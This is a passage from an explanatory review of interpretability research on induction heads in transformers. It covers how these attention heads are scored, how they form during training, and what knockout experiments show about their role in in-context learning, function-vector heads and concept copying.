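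Earlier behavioural work had suggested the opposite. Armeni and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found that disturbing the context more than 50 tokens back did not affect a transformer's loss, and a 2021 study that found that transformers relied mostly on local word patterns. Those studies measured predictions on new text, where long exact repetitions are presumably rare, so an average could easily hide an ability that shows up when a list is repeated.

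The simplest induction rule doesn't fully explain GPT-2's result. Because commas separate the nouns, the current token is almost always a comma when the model has to predict a noun. A head that matched only the current token would match all the earlier commas equally and spread its attention over the whole list. It would recall the nouns but not their order. To predict "vapor" after "county, muscle," a model has to use "muscle" as well as the comma. Olsson and colleagues report that some induction heads match several preceding tokens, and such heads could account for the result.

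Armeni and colleagues scrambled the key and query weights in all twelve layers of GPT-2, and surprisal on repeated lists of related nouns rose from 3% to 90%. The scrambled model also did no better when the repeated list kept its original order than when it was shuffled. This shows that recall depends on learned attention, but the study did not look for induction heads, and scrambling every layer destroys far more than those heads.

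Depth alone was not enough for a model to recall the order of a list either. Two layers make induction heads possible, but among the smaller models trained on the Wikipedia text, one with three layers had the same surprisal, 85%, for repeated and shuffled lists. Matching on the comma alone would produce this pattern. So would simple copying, and simple copying may be all the one-layer model was doing when it gave a similar result.

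### What a high score leaves open

The random-token test identifies what a head does on repeated random tokens. The same head may do something else, or something more, in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues gave examples from their 13-billion-parameter model, where prefix matching has a maximum score of 1:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying | Behaviour on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Continues repeated names and sentences |
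| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the word in another language that should come next |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Finds an earlier line of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal |

The pattern-matching head has the highest prefix-matching score, yet on suitable prompts it gave about 65% of its attention to lines that shared a pattern with the current one, often with no words in common. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". Nobody could have predicted this from its scores on random tokens. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 also act as position pointers in the IOI task. The scores also form a continuum, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on the threshold a researcher chooses.

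A replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, published alongside the paper, measured how closely real heads follow the rule. Redwood replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and compared the increase in loss with the increase from removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token, recovered about 65%. Letting it also match pairs of tokens recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from attention that neither rule describes.

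The test can also miss heads. Olsson and colleagues noticed that some heads matched prefixes in real text but scored unusually low on random sequences without a special token at the start. They added the token to the prefix-matching test but forgot to add it to the copying test.

### How the heads form in training

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how the parts of an induction circuit develop during training. In their task, the model sees a list of item–label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. A two-layer model with one head per layer learned the key route described above, in which the first head attends to the previous position and the second matches the item.

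To analyse the process mathematically, they simplified the model and started all its weights at zero. The simplified model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vectors that represent items and labels, or 114,688 if $D$ is 64. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, training can move these weights along only 19 independent directions. In experiments, only three grew large, one for each part of an induction head. Training those three alone gave almost the same result and was slightly faster.

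With further assumptions, they proved that the three parts always emerge in the same order, for a list of $N$ pairs:

1. The output step comes first, in time proportional to $N$. Before the heads have learned where to attend, they average over everything in the list. That average contains the right label, so passing it to the output already helps a little.
2. The matching step follows, in time proportional to $N^2$. Even an untrained first head brings each label a weak trace of its item, and the second head can begin to use it.
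3. The previous-token step comes last, soon after the matching step. Once the other two are in place, training strongly favours a first head that attends to the right item.

A finished model uses them in the reverse order. For long lists, doubling the number of pairs makes the whole process take about four times as long. Muşat and colleagues suggest that closely spaced repetition in natural text may speed up learning by shortening the effective context. This fits Lieberum's earlier informal observation that models easily learn induction from synthetic sequences of only four tokens.

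The proofs apply to a much simpler setting than a language model. Items and labels are unrelated vectors rather than words, and each layer has one head, whose output is kept separate instead of being added to a shared sum. The proof of the order in which the three parts form also assumes that only those parts can change and that the question always concerns the last pair. It plausibly explains why the parts appear together, but a model trained on ordinary text has many heads and many other things to learn, so its induction heads may form in a different order.

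## How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues studied how induction heads form because they suspected that these heads do far more than continue exact repetitions. They proposed that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning in large transformers, where in-context learning means the fall in loss as a model reads more of a text. This would require the heads to match loosely as well as literally. When the text resembles an earlier passage, they would promote something similar to what followed that passage.

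The researchers called their evidence preliminary and indirect. It came from 34 models and more than 50,000 knockouts of single heads, and it was much stronger for small models than for large ones.

### The score

To measure in-context learning, they compared a model's average loss at two places in a text:

$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token, so a higher score is better. (Parts of the paper subtract in the other order, which only changes the sign.) The texts were 512 tokens long, so token 500 is near the end. The first 50 tokens are usually enough for a model to identify the language and the kind of document. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

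The score measures how much a model's predictions improve within a text, not how well it predicts overall. Every model with more than one layer, including one with 13 billion parameters, ended up with a score near 0.4. The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of that advantage in the first ten tokens, before the span that the score measures.

A model can get a higher in-context learning score by predicting early tokens worse. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a looped one that runs a block of eight layers twice. The looped model's loss fell more between the early and late tokens, but it was higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the text.

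### The jump during training

The in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 for the first few billion tokens of training, then rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss briefly fell faster, which left a small bump in its curve. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their scores did not jump. Small models trained only on books went through the same change as those trained on a broader mix.

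Olsson and colleagues also looked at which predictions changed, using the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. "The Dursleys" occurs several times and is four tokens long. After the jump, the model was much better at predicting the last token, "leys". It got worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had occurred twice before, each time followed by "Dursley", so the model now predicted "D".

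An induction head would make exactly this mistake. The mistake is better evidence than the success, because a model could get better at "Dursleys" in many ways, such as by keeping track of who the story is about. A general improvement in the model's English would not explain why it got worse at "Mrs Potter". Still, this is one passage, chosen as an illustration, and any mechanism that copies what followed the last "Mrs" would make the same error.

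The timing is weaker evidence. The researchers had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, so in most of these models, changes at 2.2 and 4.2 billion tokens would fall between the same two checkpoints. Induction heads also need one layer to use another layer's output, and if models learn to do that in general during this window, other mechanisms could appear at the same time. The researchers considered this common cause the most compelling alternative explanation for large models. The mechanism behind the score could also change while the score stays constant, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling as training continues.

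*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) found that training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but accuracy at copying from the context jumped only at about 15 billion. Models trained with different batch sizes began to copy after about 38,000 updates, regardless of how many tokens they had processed. Induction heads developed in shallower layers before deeper ones. The first induction heads may therefore appear well before a model copies reliably.

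### Making induction easier, then removing it

The experiment that let heads blend each key with the previous one adds to the evidence from timing because the researchers changed the model directly. If induction heads are the main cause of the jump in in-context learning, this change should make the jump appear in one-layer models and might make it happen earlier in deeper ones. If the heads are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should happen earlier and the rest should happen when it did before.

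The jump did appear in the one-layer models, and it came earlier in two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump. A large model could have that mechanism and still do most of its in-context learning in some other way.

Knockouts test which components a trained model uses. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning score came from the induction heads. This result is easy to interpret because, without MLPs, only the attention heads can carry information from earlier text into the logits.

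The method affects which heads appear responsible for in-context learning. The researchers ran the model once to record every head's attention, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention held at the recorded values. When they removed a previous-token head, the induction head that relied on it still attended to the right place. The induction head therefore appears to do alone what requires both heads.

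Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. The researchers' explanation was that a model can predict some tokens either by ordinary means or from the context. If removing heads worsens the ordinary prediction, the context makes more of a difference.

They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Models | Induction heads supply some in-context learning | Induction heads supply most of it |
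|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

MLPs make knockouts harder to interpret, since removing an unimportant head might shift an MLP's input enough to disrupt it. No knockouts were run on the large models. A larger model has more heads to remove and each test takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than the model does. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues likewise state the causal result for the attention-only model and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

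*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports knockout experiments on small public models with MLPs. Removing the strongest induction head impaired copying significantly more than removing a random head in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. Induction heads may still contribute to copying in GPT-2, because it has several and the experiment removed only one.

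### What literal copying had not suggested

In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that perform translation and pattern matching. An exact copying rule gives no reason to expect such heads.

The researchers gave the translation head the same sentence in English, French and German, and its attention jumped back and forth where the word order differed. The head did not always raise the score of the right translation directly, and they guessed that later layers complete the translation.

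The test of the pattern-matching head used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. The head put 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind as the current one, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly over the four kinds. It then only has to copy the number from one of those lines.

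These examples make the broad hypothesis plausible, but the researchers picked them by hand and did not test how much the model's answers depend on the heads.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a related ability in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. In a sequence made by randomly joining many copies of the groups "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", the token after "c" is "a" within the second group but "b" within the third. A head that matches only "c" can't distinguish these cases.

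Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict such sequences from the context alone. Some of their induction heads, mostly in later layers, learned to attend to the token from the right kind of group, while others in earlier layers did not. Knocking out all the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made the 3-billion-parameter model do much worse. Knocking out the same number of other heads had little effect.

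The researchers also traced where one of the adaptive heads, induction head 14.3 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gets its information. Head 13.4 attends to the previous token. When they removed it, head 14.3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones from the right group.

Adaptive heads also help in ordinary text. In a prompt that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, one such head favoured "Antonio" after the final "San" when the sentence was about the Alamo. Such a head could not have prevented the "Mrs Potter" mistake, because "Potter" had never followed "Mrs" before.

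These knockouts are strong evidence that induction heads do more than repeat the token that followed the current one last time. They don't show how much ordinary prediction depends on the heads, because a model has little else to use in sequences of random tokens.

### Learning a task from examples

"In-context learning" more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues discussed this meaning but chose to measure falling loss because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of tasks. They expected the two to correlate on average.

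Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether both depend on the same heads. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about what the task is. To find the latter, they proceeded like this:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms.
2. Shuffle the answers in a new prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer show the task.
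3. Insert the averaged output and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

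Because of this correlation, knocking out many induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt first found that knocking out induction heads reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks, as earlier studies had. They then repeated the knockouts while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

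The order was reversed on the loss-based score. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. So the conclusion drawn from these knockouts depends on how a researcher defines in-context learning.

There is strong evidence that larger models can learn from examples without the heads that do induction and little else. The result is less clear for heads that score highly on both measures, because leaving them intact can't show which of their two functions the model relies on.

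*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) has the same ambiguity. Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of induction heads from each layer of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on simple few-shot tasks fell by 15–23% of its original value, while the effect of removing random heads ranged from a 4% fall to a 17% rise. They did not exclude function-vector heads from the removal, so some of the fall may come from losing heads that are both types.

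Their main experiment mixed snippets of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, into the training text to train the models to copy. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on the simple few-shot tasks. The snippets replaced some of the natural text in the other models' training, which may have hurt their performance.

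How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it gets its depth. Kapl and colleagues studied a looped model and a "grown" one, which starts shallow and gains layers during training by duplicating existing ones. Duplication spreads early induction heads through the network. Both models relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for predicting later tokens. Function-vector heads also remained important in both.

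Few-shot tasks also differ from each other. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models example lists of 14 letters, each list followed by a copy, and asked them to copy a new list. In Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed performance more than removing random heads. The models learn this task from examples, but the task is copying, so the result is compatible with what Yin and Steinhardt found.

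### Copying words and copying meanings

Translation lies somewhere between copying a list and naming a capital city, because the prompt contains the meaning of the right word but not the word itself. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy meanings. They used words that models split into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"), and searched for heads whose output just before the word helped the model predict its second token. A head that copies one token at a time should help predict "w" but not yet "ax".

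The heads they found, which they called concept induction heads, attend to the end of the word to be copied, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. Token induction heads attend to the word's next token instead. The two sets of heads had little overlap.

In Llama 2 7B, knocking out the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Knocking out the concept heads harmed those three tasks but not nonsense copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either knockout, presumably because either kind of head is enough. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

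Removing 32 token heads made models paraphrase text they should have repeated. Llama 2 changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B condensed a Python loop into a single line meant to do the same thing.

Concept heads also carry different information from function-vector heads. Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating Spanish to Italian and inserted them into one translating Japanese to Chinese. The model gave the word from the Spanish prompt, translated into Chinese. When they swapped the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the model gave the original word in a different language.

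This partly supports Olsson and colleagues' idea of loose matching. But their translation head passed the random-token test, whereas most concept heads are not among the strongest token copiers. Llama 2 has at least one head, 11.2, that scores well on copying both tokens and concepts, so heads like the one they found exist but may not be typical. Whether induction heads explain translation therefore depends largely on how they are defined. Under the random-token test, other heads do much of the translation, but the broad hypothesis covers much more if an induction head is any head that finds a parallel passage and carries over its continuation.

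### Training with copying suppressed

Induction heads could help a model develop in-context learning even if the finished model no longer needs them for it. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but they saw no function-vector heads become induction heads. Few-shot accuracy started to rise when the induction heads appeared. They conjectured that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

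Testing whether a model needs that stepping stone requires changing its training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, the loss left out every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context. On the second "Mrs Dursley", for example, the "D" after "Mrs" would not count. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, so it mattered which tokens were left out.

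| Measure | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever passed 80%, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model with suppressed copying did not change abruptly during training, and its prefix matching developed gradually. It still became able to learn tasks from examples in the prompt, at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. Function-vector heads formed in it and contributed to its answers.

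The altered training may explain the last row of the table. A new pair such as "Mrs Potter" still counts towards the loss, so the training keeps the cases where expecting a repetition is a mistake and drops those where it is right. That should teach a model to avoid repeating, which helps when the answer is never among the examples. In the model trained this way, six of the ten heads with the best prefix matching lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

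Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the score that had started the debate. Over all tokens, the ordinary model's score showed the familiar jump, while that of the model with suppressed copying got worse during training. When they kept only texts in which copying a repeated pair could predict neither token 50 nor token 500, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the other model did at least as well. The original score evidently measures copying to a large extent, which helps explain why induction heads account for it so well.

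The experiment weakens the stepping-stone conjecture but doesn't rule it out. Both models did poorly on many of the tasks, and the main comparison uses only one training run per model, though two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Some prefix matching also remained. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as assembling words from their pieces, and later heads can use their output even when training doesn't reward copying.
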